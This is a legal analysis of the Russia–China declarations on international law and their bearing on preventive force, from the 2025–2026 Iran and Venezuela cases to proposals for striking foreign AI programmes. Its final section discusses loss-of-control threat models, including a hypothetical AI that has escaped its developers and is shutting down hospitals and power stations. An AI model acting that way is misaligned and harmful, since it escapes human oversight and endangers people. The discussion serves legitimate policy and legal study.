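| Further cooperation | Para 10: between the two countries | Paras 23 and 24: an invitation to all states and international organisations to uphold the same principles |

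### Self-defence enters the text

In paragraph 6 of the 2025 Declaration, the two governments condemn only unilateral military interventions "not based on individual or collective self-defense" or on Security Council resolutions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. This states the law more accurately than the 2016 sentence, which had no exceptions.

The war in Ukraine is the likely reason for the change. Russia had spent three years describing its invasion as self-defence under Article 51, and the old wording was embarrassing for it. The word "collective" was also useful because, less than two weeks before the signing, Russia and North Korea had publicly confirmed that North Korean troops had fought in Russia's Kursk region under a mutual defence treaty that refers to Article 51. China may simply have wanted a sentence that matched the Charter. Nobody has published the drafting history, so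 these motives are inferences from the timing.

The new wording both helps and harms the case against preventive strikes. The two governments now list the only grounds for intervention that they accept, which excludes humanitarian intervention, the enforcement of non-binding norms and any general claim to be protecting the world from a dangerous technology. But they do not define self-defence, repeat the Charter's condition that an armed attack must occur, or mention imminence. A government that bombed a foreign data centre and called it self-defence would be claiming one of the exceptions in paragraph 6, so Russia and China would still have to rebut the claim using the Charter and precedent.

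Paragraph 6 also omits intervention by invitation, which Russia and China presumably still do not count as "unilateral".

### Interference no longer needs regime change

A few words added to paragraph 9 may prove as important. In 2016 the ministers condemned interference in a state's internal affairs "with the aim of forging change of legitimate governments". In 2025 the governments condemn "any interference", "in particular" when the aim is to change a government. The condemnation now also covers interference with other aims, and regime change is treated as the worst example.

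The condemnation therefore now covers a state that sabotages a rival's research without intending to overthrow its government. The law still requires coercion, but both governments can now quote the broader wording. The drafters probably had sanctions, foreign broadcasting and support for opposition groups in mind. Paragraphs 21 and 22 cover cyber operations and AI separately.

### Who is bound by whose treaties

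Paragraph 5 has two new sentences about treaties. One is that treaties create neither obligations nor rights for third states without their consent. This standard rule appears in nearly the same words in Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Both governments had a practical reason to restate it. Neither country belongs to the International Criminal Court, whose founding treaty allows it to prosecute foreigners for crimes committed on the territory of a member or of a state that accepts its jurisdiction, as Ukraine had done. Russia argues that this jurisdiction imposes on it a treaty it never joined.

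The usual answer is that the Court claims jurisdiction over individuals and derives it from the state where the crime took place. A Russian who commits a crime in Ukraine is subject to Ukrainian law whether or not Russia consents, and Ukraine may let an international court try the case. The rule that a treaty does not bind states outside it is therefore sound, but it does not settle that dispute. It would be a stronger objection if a group of governments made a treaty limiting advanced AI and tried to impose it on outsiders.

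The other new sentence provides that general international law continues to govern matters that treaties do not regulate, and gives the Law of the Sea Convention as an example. The Convention's preamble has similar wording. China's interest is in the South China Sea. In a long 2018 critique of the 2016 award, the Chinese Society of International Law argued that general international law, not the Convention, governs historic rights and the status of a mainland state's distant island groups. The tribunal had held that the Convention superseded any historic rights to resources in other states' waters. The sentence is correct as a general statement, but the dispute is over whether the Convention left those matters unregulated.

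In paragraph 2, the two governments favour making law under UN auspices, but they also want to develop norms through regional and cross-regional bodies, and they name BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. This is hard to reconcile with Lavrov's complaint that Western governments write rules in small groups. However, Russia and China add that these norms should serve the "participating States", which may mean that the norms bind only members.

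### The "rules-based order" by name

In paragraph 11 the governments oppose actions that violate other countries' rights and undermine peace "under a false pretense of 'rule of law' or a 'rules-based order'". This is narrower than the position Putin and Xi took in 2023, when they rejected the replacement of international law by such an order. Here the governments object to using the phrase as a pretext for harmful acts, so a government could still use it innocently. The inclusion of "rule of law" is stranger, since the governments themselves praise the "rule of law" at sea in paragraph 18. They may have had in mind Western criticism of courts and policing in places such as Hong Kong.

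Paragraph 11 would be an answer to a state that justified a strike by appealing to unwritten rules on responsible AI development, but not to one that cited Article 51 of the UN Charter.

Sanctions now have their own clause, paragraph 8, in which the governments condemn unilateral sanctions that violate international law "and are not authorized by the Security Council". Because of the "and", the condemnation covers only sanctions that meet both conditions. As in 2016, the legal text is more cautious than the presidents' political statements. Sanctions mattered increasingly to China, and PISM suggests that fear of American secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign firms for dealing with a sanctioned country, explains the tougher language from 2024 on.

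### Central bank money

Paragraph 13, on state immunity, now lists the property of a central bank "or other monetary authority", along with diplomatic and consular property and cultural heritage. The change responds to events that began in 2022, when Western governments froze about 300 billion dollars of the Russian central bank's reserves, then debated whether to give the money to Ukraine. In April 2024 the United States passed a law that allows its president to confiscate such assets. Three weeks later Putin and Xi condemned plans to seize foreign state property, mentioned "sovereign reserves", and promised that each country would protect the other's property on its own territory.

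China has a far larger stake than Russia in the principle, because it holds more than three trillion dollars in foreign reserves and could face similar measures in a war over Taiwan.

The list in paragraph 13 resembles one in the 2004 UN convention on state immunity, which also gives special protection to central bank property. That convention protects property against measures connected with court proceedings. Western governments froze the reserves by executive order, without court proceedings, so it is disputed whether immunity rules apply at all. Some Western lawyers also defend a transfer of the money as a countermeasure, intended to make Russia stop the war and pay for the damage. Russia and China do not reject countermeasures as such. In their general statement of May 2025, they said that a state whose assets are confiscated has the right to take countermeasures.

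### Protection from prosecution

On 17 March 2023 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Xi arrived in Moscow three days later. In their 2024 statement the two governments said it was illegal to use foreign or international courts to interfere in a state's sovereign affairs. The second declaration, signed on 8 May 2025, expanded this complaint into two detailed paragraphs. The next day, a group of mostly European governments meeting in Lviv endorsed a special tribunal to try the crime of aggression against Ukraine.

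In paragraph 14 the governments distinguish two kinds of immunity. Officials have immunity for official acts, even after they leave office. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers also have "absolute" immunity while they hold office, whatever they have done. Serving leaders' immunity from national courts is well established. The International Court of Justice applied it in 2002, when it held that Belgium could not issue an arrest warrant for the Congo's serving foreign minister. But it said in the same judgment that such people may be prosecuted before certain international criminal courts. In 2019 the appeals judges of the International Criminal Court held that a head of state has no immunity there.

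The rule on official acts is much more disputed. In 2017 a majority of the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, supported exceptions for genocide, war crimes, torture and other grave offences. Roman Kolodkin of Russia and Huang Huikang of China voted against, as did several Western members. Paragraph 14 contains no such exception, which confirms what Brunk expected in 2016.

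Paragraph 15 is the only part of either declaration that resembles a bargain. The two governments "undertake to safeguard" the immunity of each other's officials from their own criminal courts. They also say they refrain from helping other states or "multilateral bodies" to prosecute each other's nationals in violation of generally recognised norms, and that they will take immunity into account when a third party asks for extradition. The promise not to help with such prosecutions applies to nationals in general, so it might cover a soldier, a hacker or an engineer as well as a minister.

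Putin gains little in practice, since China does not belong to the International Criminal Court and had no duty to arrest him. Less prominent people may gain more. A Russian officer wanted by a European country for war crimes could travel to China with greater confidence, and so could a Chinese intelligence officer indicted in the United States who visited Russia.

The 2025 Declaration is probably not a treaty. It does use the word "undertake", which is found in treaties, and the parties signed it on behalf of their states, whereas in 2016 the ministers signed for their ministries. But paragraph 15 refers to existing treaty obligations and internal regulations, and it ends by saying that the parties "may continue the dialogue on this matter". This open ending suggests that the two governments did not want an enforceable duty.

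## June 2025 to late 2026: Iran, Venezuela and the condemnation of preventive strikes

Israel began bombing Iran, a partner of Russia and China, on 13 June 2025, five weeks after the two countries wrote a self-defence exception into the 2025 Declaration. The United States joined on 22 June and hit three nuclear sites, at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Both Israel and the United States invoked self-defence. The American case rested on Article 51 of the UN Charter and did not include the phrase "rules-based order".

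### The case for the June 2025 strikes

According to Völkerrechtsblog, on the first day Israel's representative told the Security Council that Iran had enriched uranium beyond any civilian need, obstructed inspectors, worked on trigger mechanisms and warhead plans, and recruited more nuclear scientists. All of these are preparations short of an attack. Four days later Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) classifies Israel's formal letter of 17 June as a claim of anticipatory self-defence and the American letter of 27 June as one of collective self-defence.

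The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025) defends the June strikes by citing both past attacks and a future threat. It treats the strikes as the latest stage of an existing "international armed conflict" because Iran had fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel in 2024. It also calls a "potential nuclear device" in Iranian hands an existential threat, and says it would be "catastrophically dangerous" to assume that Iran would not use it.

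The missile attacks of 2024 were armed attacks, but they had ended eight months before the June 2025 strikes. Force used in response to an attack that has ended is a reprisal, which the Friendly Relations Declaration forbids. The argument about future attacks has a different weakness, because the letter never uses the word "imminent". Even under Michael Schmitt's generous test, the victim must have reached its last opportunity to defend itself. The letter covers Iran's hostility at length and its capability in part, but on timing it says only that diplomacy had failed, not that June 2025 was the last chance to act.

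Opinio Juris adds the practical objection that the strikes left less evidence for any later argument about whether an Iranian bomb was imminent. They cut off inspectors' access, and the IAEA could no longer account for about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

### Russia and China in the Council

The Council met on the day of the American strikes. According to the UN meeting summary *United States Bombing of Iran’s Nuclear Facilities Marks ‘Perilous Turn’*, Russia's representative accused Washington of "wholesale disregard" for international law and the Charter. He called it hypocritical to urge restraint on Iran when it had not started the fighting. He recalled how Colin Powell, then US Secretary of State, had waved a test tube in the same chamber in 2003 to justify invading Iraq. He also said that Iran had a right to a civilian nuclear programme under the Non-Proliferation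 Treaty. China's representative said that the Council could not stand idly by and that dialogue was the only way out.

In the summary of their speeches, neither man addressed what Article 51 requires. Sierra Leone's delegate did, observing that the United States had acted without the Council's authorisation and without clearly invoking self-defence against an imminent attack. In a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated, Iran made the stricter argument that Article 51 allows self-defence "only if an armed attack occurs". Russia would have found it hard to endorse that argument after its own notification of February 2022. China had no such difficulty, so its silence on the point is more surprising.

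Russia, China and Pakistan circulated a draft resolution calling for a ceasefire. It condemned attacks on Iran's nuclear sites but did not name the United States or Israel, as RTÉ (2025) reported. The sponsors may have left the names out to attract the nine votes they needed, or to make an American veto look worse. A ceasefire took hold two days later, and they never put the draft to a vote. This was understandable as diplomacy, but it gave up a legal benefit, because a vote would have made all fifteen members take a position on preventive strikes, as the Council's members had done over Osirak.

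Other members differed mostly in how much they said. Pakistan's delegate called the attack on sites under IAEA safeguards a clear breach of international law, and Algeria's said much the same. Iraq's delegate, whose country had lost its own reactor in 1981, warned of a dangerous precedent. Britain stressed that it had taken no part and asked for de-escalation. France told Iran not to retaliate and to stop its nuclear escalation, Denmark urged it to return to talks, and Greece wanted inspectors back at work. In the UN's summary, none of these four European governments endorsed or rejected the American legal claim.

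That reticence does not create a new right to bomb nuclear programmes, since silence is poor evidence of legal conviction. But it differs sharply from the response in 1981, when the United States itself voted to condemn Israel. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) quotes Washington's statement at the time that a state's military capacity to destroy another "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". Russia and China could cite that statement as strong support for their case against the letter of June 2025.

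### Sanctions that returned without a vote

Russia and China jointly hold that only the Security Council may impose sanctions, and in the autumn of 2025 the Council's own procedure for restoring them was used against Iran. Under the resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement, any participant could report a serious breach, and the earlier UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to stop the process, although both had voted for the resolution.

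Britain, France and Germany started the process in August. On 19 September only four of the fifteen Council members voted to keep the sanctions off. A Russian and Chinese draft that would have delayed their return by six months failed a week later, also with four votes in favour. Russia and China replied that the Europeans had broken the agreement and so could not use its procedures, and refused to accept that the sanctions were back. The dispute continued into 2026, when the two governments objected to a Council meeting on the subject. France answered, according to a United Nations transcript, that the sanctions had returned in full conformity with paragraphs 11 and 12 of the resolution.

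Russia and China make a respectable argument about a party that fails to perform its side of a bargain. But their position is awkward because they treat the Council as the highest authority on sanctions, and most of its members disagreed with them. When they say they support no sanctions without the Council's approval, they now rely on their own interpretation of its decisions.

### Caracas, January 2026

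On 3 January 2026 American special forces raided Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, and flew them to New York to face drug charges. Two days later the American ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, described the raid to the Security Council as a law enforcement operation. Russia and China condemned the raid and demanded Maduro's release. The Council adopted no resolution, and the United States could have vetoed any that criticised the raid.

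The joint position fits the Venezuelan case better than the Iranian one. The UN Charter's ban on force has no exception for arrests, and a state may not enforce its criminal law in another country without that government's consent. When Israeli agents abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960, the Security Council asked Israel to make appropriate reparation, although hardly anyone sympathised with him. After American troops invaded Panama in 1989 and brought its ruler, Manuel Noriega, to Miami for trial, the General Assembly voted 75 to 20 to call the invasion a flagrant violation of international law.

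Russia and China could also quote their own texts. The clause on laws applied abroad, in paragraph 4 of the 2016 Declaration, fits an armed raid to carry out an American indictment at least as well as penalties on banks. Russia and China wrote paragraph 14 of the 2025 Declaration, on the immunity of serving leaders, with Putin's arrest warrant in mind. Within eight months it also covered, at least on paper, Nicolás Maduro, whom the United States had captured.

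Washington can argue that Maduro had no immunity because it had not recognised him as president since 2019. American courts refused Noriega immunity partly because their government had never accepted him as Panama's head of state. The argument is weak as international law, since it lets the arresting government decide who is immune, but many other governments also rejected Maduro's claim to have won the 2024 election. Russia and China have a stronger argument on the ban on force, because the raid was an armed attack on Venezuelan territory whoever was entitled to govern the country.

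### The second war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran retaliated against targets across the region, including data centres in the Gulf. On 10 March the United States sent the Council a second, more sweeping letter under Article 51. In the letter, as quoted by Lawfare's managing editor, Tyler McBrien, the United States accused Iran of "an unprovoked religious war of annihilation" against Israel and of hiding behind Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis.

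The most detailed criticism is a Just Security article by a lawyer who used to help draft such letters for the US government. He first addresses the claim that the new campaign belonged to an "ongoing international armed conflict". This resembles a theory of the late Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein, who held that a state fighting a war of self-defence may continue until it has crushed the enemy, without asking at each stage whether more force is necessary. The lawyer objects that this reasoning confuses the law on how armies fight once a conflict exists with the law on whether a state may resort to force at all. He points out that Russia has been in an armed conflict with Ukraine since 2014, which did not make its invasion lawful.

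The facts were also against the claim. In June 2025 the American defence secretary said the strikes had led to a ceasefire and the end of a twelve-day war. When fighting resumed eight months later, the administration sent fresh notifications to Congress and the Council, which suggests that it too regarded the renewed fighting as a new use of force.

Unlike the 2025 letter, this one uses the word "imminence". It says that any judgement of imminence must account for Iran's decades of malign conduct, going back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. But past hostility is little evidence of when a government might act, even if it shows what that government might want to do. If a bad enough record could replace evidence about timing, a state could lawfully attack a long-standing enemy at any time. Just Security also cites American officials against the letter. Secretary of State Marco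 Rubio had said shortly before the war that Iran was not enriching uranium at the time, and the director of the National Counterterrorism Center resigned on 17 March, writing that Iran had posed no imminent threat.

The letter says that peaceful measures had again been "attempted and exhausted". But Oman, the mediator, had said just before the attack that technical talks would continue the following week. Talks had also been planned in 2025, when Iran's representative told the Council that Israel had struck two days before a round of negotiations due on 15 June. Israel's representative countered that Iran had used the negotiating table as "camouflage" while it built missiles and enriched uranium. In May 2026, Russia and China adopted Iran's version and made it central to their complaint.

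Some American allies acted on their objections this time. According to Just Security, Spain, and Britain at first, restricted military cooperation to avoid complicity in a war they considered illegal. A range of European leaders later refused to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz by force. Refusals like these are better evidence against a right of preventive attack than anything Russia said, because they came from friendly governments that had something to lose by refusing. Moscow and Beijing would have condemned the war whatever its legal basis.

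### What the May 2026 statements condemn

Putin visited Beijing on 19 and 20 May 2026, and he and Xi issued two joint statements. The longer one covers subjects ranging from missile defence to the Amur tiger. Friends of Socialist China's *China and Russia agree joint statement on Further Strengthening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation* contains a machine translation of the Chinese foreign ministry's text. ABC News' *Xi, Putin condemn 'treacherous' strikes, urge US to end Iran war* (2026) gives English wording from the Kremlin's version for some key clauses.

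The two presidents agree that American and Israeli strikes on Iran "breach international law and fundamental norms of international relations". This legal verdict names the states concerned, which the draft resolution of June 2025 did not. But the presidents give no reasons for it. They do not mention Article 51 in that passage or explain why the American claim of self-defence fails, and they avoid the word "aggression".

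In another passage they condemn, without naming anyone, "treacherous military strikes", the use of negotiations as cover for preparing them, the assassination of leaders, the provocation of regime change, and the "brazen kidnapping" of national leaders for trial. The last can only refer to Maduro, and the others fit what was done to Iran. According to the Chinese text, such acts seriously violate the purposes and principles of the UN Charter.

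"Treacherous" is a word from the law of war, which forbids killing an enemy by treachery, for example by pretending to negotiate under a flag of truce. That rule does not cover ordinary diplomacy before a war, and the law on when states may use force does not separately prohibit attacking during talks. The complaint is still legally useful because force in self-defence must be necessary, and a state with talks scheduled for the following week will struggle to show that it had no alternative. Russia and China do not make this argument explicitly, although it would work even against governments with a broad view of imminence.

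The passage that mentions preventive strikes by name is about missiles. The presidents complain that nuclear-armed states and their allies plan to station short- and medium-range missiles near other nuclear powers. They also criticise alliance members that adopt strategies such as the "kill chain" and "counterattack capabilities", and carry out "pre-emptive and preventive missile strikes" to decapitate and disarm an enemy. They strongly condemn all this as seriously destabilising and provocative, but they do not call it illegal.

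This is a poor statement of the law on preventive self-defence. It groups pre-emptive strikes with preventive ones, though lawyers treat an attack on a missile about to be launched very differently from an attack on a factory that might produce one. "Kill chain" is South Korea's name for a plan to destroy North Korean missiles when a launch looks imminent, which many lawyers would accept as anticipatory self-defence. "Counterattack capabilities" evidently refers to Japan, whose 2022 security strategy says that Japan may not strike first when no armed attack has occurred. The condemnation is mainly about the military balance in Asia and Europe. It covers some plans that are arguably lawful and does not call any of them unlawful.

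Elsewhere in the same statement, the presidents condemn military intervention that lacks a basis in "individual or collective self-defense" or in a Security Council decision. They also reaffirm the 2025 Declaration. They therefore keep the exception for self-defence and again leave the term undefined.

The statement thus condemns the Iran war as unlawful and certain military strategies as dangerous, but it does not reject preventive self-defence as a legal doctrine. One can infer a rejection, because if self-defence is an exception and the strikes on Iran broke the law, the two governments must believe that those strikes were not self-defence, even though Washington had pointed to a future nuclear weapon. This inference has some value as evidence of *opinio juris*, but it is not conclusive, because the two governments might have thought that preventive force is sometimes lawful and that Iran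 posed no real threat. A government planning a strike on some other technology could then argue that its strike would be lawful because the threat it faced was real.

Russia and China probably left the gap open on purpose, or at least had reasons not to close it. Russia justified its invasion of Ukraine by citing a danger that was still developing. China may want the freedom to act early over Taiwan, although it regards Taiwan as an internal matter to which the ban on force between states does not apply. Neither government has explained the omission.

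Russia and China's treatment of Japan better shows how they think a state should respond to a dangerous programme in another country. They accuse Japan of stockpiling sensitive nuclear material on a large scale with "no credible civilian use". The American representative had said nearly the same about Iran's nuclear activities in June 2025. Russia and China, however, propose a lawful response. They urge Japan to honour its treaty obligations and ask the IAEA to watch other countries that show an interest in nuclear weapons. This consistency is useful to them, but it is easy to maintain while Japan has no bomb and is protected by an American security guarantee.

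The presidents also repeated the 2025 rule on immunity for serving leaders and added that it is "unacceptable" to arrest or try foreign officials "who enjoy immunity", such as heads of state, in violation of recognised rules. The addition is clearly a response to Maduro's capture. Because it protects only officials who already enjoy immunity, it does not resolve Washington's claim that Maduro was no longer one of them.

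The presidents also condemn "external coercion by force", but only when its aim is to damage Eurasian unity and cooperation among the continent's states. This is much narrower than the Charter, which forbids force on every continent, whatever the attacker's aim. The presidents' wording would not cover Venezuela, and the word "external" leaves out a Eurasian power that invades its neighbour. Russia and China used the formula again in a joint statement of October 2026, which condemned outside pressure, including force, meant to disrupt Eurasian solidarity, according to Teraz.sk's *Čína a Rusko kritizujú deštruktívne vonkajšie zasahovanie v Eurázii* (2026). CNA's *China, Russia slam 'destructive external interference' in Eurasia* (2026) reported that they cast such interference as the main threat to the region's stability.

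### When the other side stops defending the order

For years Lavrov had said that the West invented rules and pretended they were law. By 2026 the American government was making little effort to present its rules as law. Rubio had already dismissed the postwar order as obsolete, and after the Caracas raid President Trump threatened Mexico, Colombia and Cuba with military action and renewed his threat to annex Greenland.

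On 20 January 2026 Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the story of the rules-based order had always been "partially false". He said the strongest states had exempted themselves when it suited them, and international law was applied more or less strictly depending on who was accused and who was the victim. Countries like Canada had gone along with the fiction, he said, because American power gave them open sea lanes, a stable financial system and collective security, but he argued that this bargain no longer worked.

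Much of this could have come from one of Lavrov's speeches, but Carney drew a different conclusion. He wanted middle powers to work together and to stay committed to sovereignty, territorial integrity and the ban on force except where the UN Charter allows it. He was dropping the phrase "rules-based order" while still supporting international law, which is what Russia and China say everyone should do. The invasion of Ukraine also violates his principles as clearly as the seizure of Greenland would. This makes him a more difficult opponent for Moscow than a government that still talked about "rules".

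The shorter of the two statements, on a multipolar world, shows how Russia and China adjusted. In the translation in Friends of Socialist China's *China and Russia issue joint statement on advocating global multipolarity*, the presidents still say that rules established by a few states cannot replace generally accepted international law, but they do not use the phrase "rules-based order". They give more prominence to the danger of a return to the "law of the jungle", a phrase Reuters used in the headline of *Russia, China in warning over return to ‘law of the jungle’* (2026). They also ask major countries to discipline themselves and not to abuse their strength, which is more a moral appeal than a legal one. In the longer statement, they praise the world trading system for being "based on rules", so they do not object to the word when they approve of the rules.

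Russian officials adapted their earlier argument to these events. Yuri Ushakov, Putin's foreign policy aide, opened the Primakov Readings, an annual foreign policy conference in Moscow, on 23 June 2026. He repeated the claim that the "collective West" was trying to replace the postwar system with an order based on rules it had made up. But according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, he added that this order's only rule was the right of the strong. The next day Lavrov told the conference that the West was imposing a "game without rules".

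This accusation differs from the one Lavrov made in 2021, when he objected that a small group was writing standards and holding outsiders to them. A government that follows no standards cannot be guilty of that. Ushakov combined the two accusations by treating the rules as a disguise for force, but there is little sign of that disguise in recent American practice. The closest example is a sentence in the June 2025 letter, where Washington accuses Iran of violating both the Charter and "the norms of civilized nations". That is the kind of vague standard, with colonial overtones, that Lavrov had complained about, but Washington still based its legal claim on Article 51.

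The term "collective West" was also less accurate in 2026 than before. Spain had restricted its cooperation with the Iran war on legal grounds, and Denmark, a NATO member, was the target of an American territorial claim. Ushakov's account leaves out Western governments that cite the Charter against Washington. China usually avoids this problem by referring to "some countries" in its texts.

Lavrov used the example of Greenland to criticize the UN. According to the state news agency RIA Novosti, he said that a spokesman for the Secretary-General had called for the Greenland question to be settled under international law, respecting both Denmark's territorial integrity and the right of self-determination. When Russian journalists asked whether the same principles applied to Crimea, Lavrov said, the spokesman answered that only territorial integrity did. Lavrov added that the UN's senior officials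 were all citizens of NATO countries.

The two cases are less similar than Lavrov suggests. Danish law has recognised the Greenlanders as a people since 2009 and gives them a route to independence, so the two principles can both apply in Greenland. Both principles forbid annexation by an outside power, which is what happened in Crimea. Lavrov might fairly say that the spokesman should have explained this. But he was accusing the UN Secretariat of bias in order to defend an annexation that the General Assembly had rejected in 2014, which is hard to reconcile with a joint position based on the UN's authority.

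So the contrast between the Charter and the "rules-based order" is now much less useful as an argument against Washington. Russia and China would do better to argue about the conditions of self-defence, as Iran and Sierra Leone did, than to repeat that the West makes up its own rules. Fewer Western governments would now disagree with them about those conditions, provided that Russia and China also applied them to Ukraine.

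### The Shenzhen declaration

In November 2026 the United States endorsed part of the joint Russian-Chinese position. Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a four-point declaration, published in China Military's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In the third point they called state consent and the immunity of officials matters "of paramount importance" and agreed that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction.

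An American president had now endorsed consent and immunity, both central themes of the 2016 and 2025 Declarations, less than eleven months after his forces took Maduro from Caracas to stand trial. The three leaders had a common interest in agreeing, and none had to change any policy to do so. The Court had issued a warrant for Putin, and Washington had sanctioned the Court's judges and prosecutors over cases involving Americans and Israelis.

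They agreed on very little about the use of force. They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one, and promised to discuss nuclear risks and proliferation. They did not mention self-defence, preventive strikes or Iran. A Chinese lawyer might quote the sentence on state consent against an American attack, since no government consents to the bombing of its own territory. Washington would reply that the sentence is about courts, and the rest of the third point supports that reading.

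## 2025 to 2026: Arguments for armed force against AI programs, and the answers to them

Xi, Putin and Trump did not mention AI in the Shenzhen declaration. The four points Xinhua published cover UN reform, refined oil products, international courts and nuclear war. By then, private researchers in the United States had published two detailed proposals under which states might use armed force to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task. Neither proposal is government policy, but a government that wanted to bomb a foreign data centre would probably draw on their reasoning.

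### The two proposals

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They reason that a state that built superintelligence and kept control of it could dominate its rivals, while one that lost control would endanger everyone. Rivals would have reason to stop the project in either case, and a state that knew this would hesitate to start. The three believe this already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

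Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to escalate by steps. Spies would find out what a rival was building, and then insiders and hackers might covertly sabotage its AI training. States would then move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles are probably unnecessary, because data centres are easy to sabotage by other means. But they point out that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground can take three to five times as long.

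The paper is more a forecast and a strategy than a legal case. Its historical parallels include Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American officials' consideration of crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Both are clear examples of what Beijing objects to. The paper also describes the sabotage as "preventive". A government that used that word in a letter to the Security Council would concede the main legal point.

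MAIM also has a legal problem that arises before anyone attacks. It works only if each side knows that the other is ready to act, and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids threats of force as well as its use. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. Nuclear deterrence can pass that test because a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, which may be lawful self-defence, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to attack a rival for developing AI.

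Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, pay more attention to law. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI. In November 2025 they published a complete draft treaty for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and require monitoring of runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. These limits are low, because by the estimate they use, the Chinese company DeepSeek needed about four times the permitted maximum to train its R1 model, and 16 such chips cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

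In Article XII of the draft, "Protective Actions", Scher and colleagues cite Article 51 of the UN Charter and add that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". A party could act on credible evidence that any state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, was developing superintelligence or was about to. It could sabotage the work with cyberattacks, seize chips, or destroy hardware with military force. Such actions would be a last resort, and except in urgent cases the party would first try measures such as trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, could not be a pretext for annexation or regime change, and would end once the danger had passed.

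The other parties would promise not to retaliate. No prior vote would be needed, and the coalition's executive council, initially the United States and China, would review the action afterwards. The acting party would have to publish its aims, but Article XII does not mention the report to the Security Council that the Charter requires.

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Security Council's own powers, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the June 2025 strikes on Iran, and Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998. These examples show that states do attack weapons programmes, but they do little to show that states may legally do so alone. Only the Council can exercise its powers. No government has officially admitted to Stuxnet, so none has defended its legality. Desert Fox had no explicit Council authorisation, and Russia recalled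 its ambassador from Washington in protest.

### Stretching "imminent"

The most natural justification for a strike is self-defence against an imminent attack, with "imminent" read broadly. The best version of this argument uses Michael Schmitt's idea that a state may act at its last opportunity to defend itself. If a state waits for its rival to finish a superintelligent system, that system may be able to disable the state's forces and power grid before the state can respond. The last opportunity would then come during training, long before anyone ordered an attack. The argument can also draw on the suggestion by Hendrycks and colleagues that AI might locate hidden nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would leave a nuclear power without its deterrent.

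But Schmitt also requires that the adversary has committed itself to attacking, and training a model is poor evidence of that because companies train models to sell them. Scher and colleagues avoid this difficulty by changing what has to be imminent. Under Article XII, a party may act if someone "imminently intends" to start developing superintelligence, whether or not they intend to attack anyone. This test departs from Article 51, which concerns armed attacks, and the American lawyers Corn and Jensen do not regard AI development as an armed attack. The legal scholars Grimal and Pollard argued in 2022 for loosening imminence because of AI, but they were writing about AI systems that authorise a defensive response, not about AI as a target.

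Russia and China left self-defence undefined in the 2025 Declaration, so they would have to rely on Article 51 and the Osirak resolution. An attacker could respond to Russia by citing Russia's own notification of February 2022. The attacker would have to respond to China by arguing that a strict reading of Article 51 obliges a state to wait for its own destruction.

That is a serious moral objection, but it does not support a state's case for using force if the state can show only that an attack may become possible. Most international lawyers would reject that case regardless of the Russia–China declaration.

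### A host state that will not stop a dangerous laboratory

An attacker could adapt a counter-terrorism doctrine to justify striking a reckless private laboratory whose government has no hostile plans. Under that doctrine, the victim of an armed group may strike the group abroad if the host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. The United States relied on the doctrine in September 2014, when it told the UN why it was bombing Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent.

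The comparison is closest if the harm has already begun. Suppose an AI system has escaped its developers' control and is shutting down foreign hospitals and power stations from a data centre that the host government refuses to switch off. People are dying, and telling their governments to wait would seem perverse. Even so, lawyers would argue about whether an unintended event can be an "attack". In the 2003 Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice gave some weight to whether Iran had aimed specifically at American ships.

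The comparison fails before any such harm occurs, because the doctrine addresses groups that have attacked or are about to, and a laboratory with poor safety practices has not attacked anyone. Such a laboratory is more like a badly run chemical plant or reactor. A state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states. If it fails to, those states may demand that it stop, claim compensation, and take countermeasures short of force. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, no government claimed a right to bomb the other Soviet reactors of the same design.

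China has rejected the doctrine even for armed groups. At an informal Security Council meeting in February 2021, it said that a state using force against a non-state group abroad should have the consent of the state concerned. Russia and China could also quote the declaration's paragraph on terrorism, which requires action against terrorists to comply fully with the Charter, and ask why a software company should have less protection than a terrorist group.

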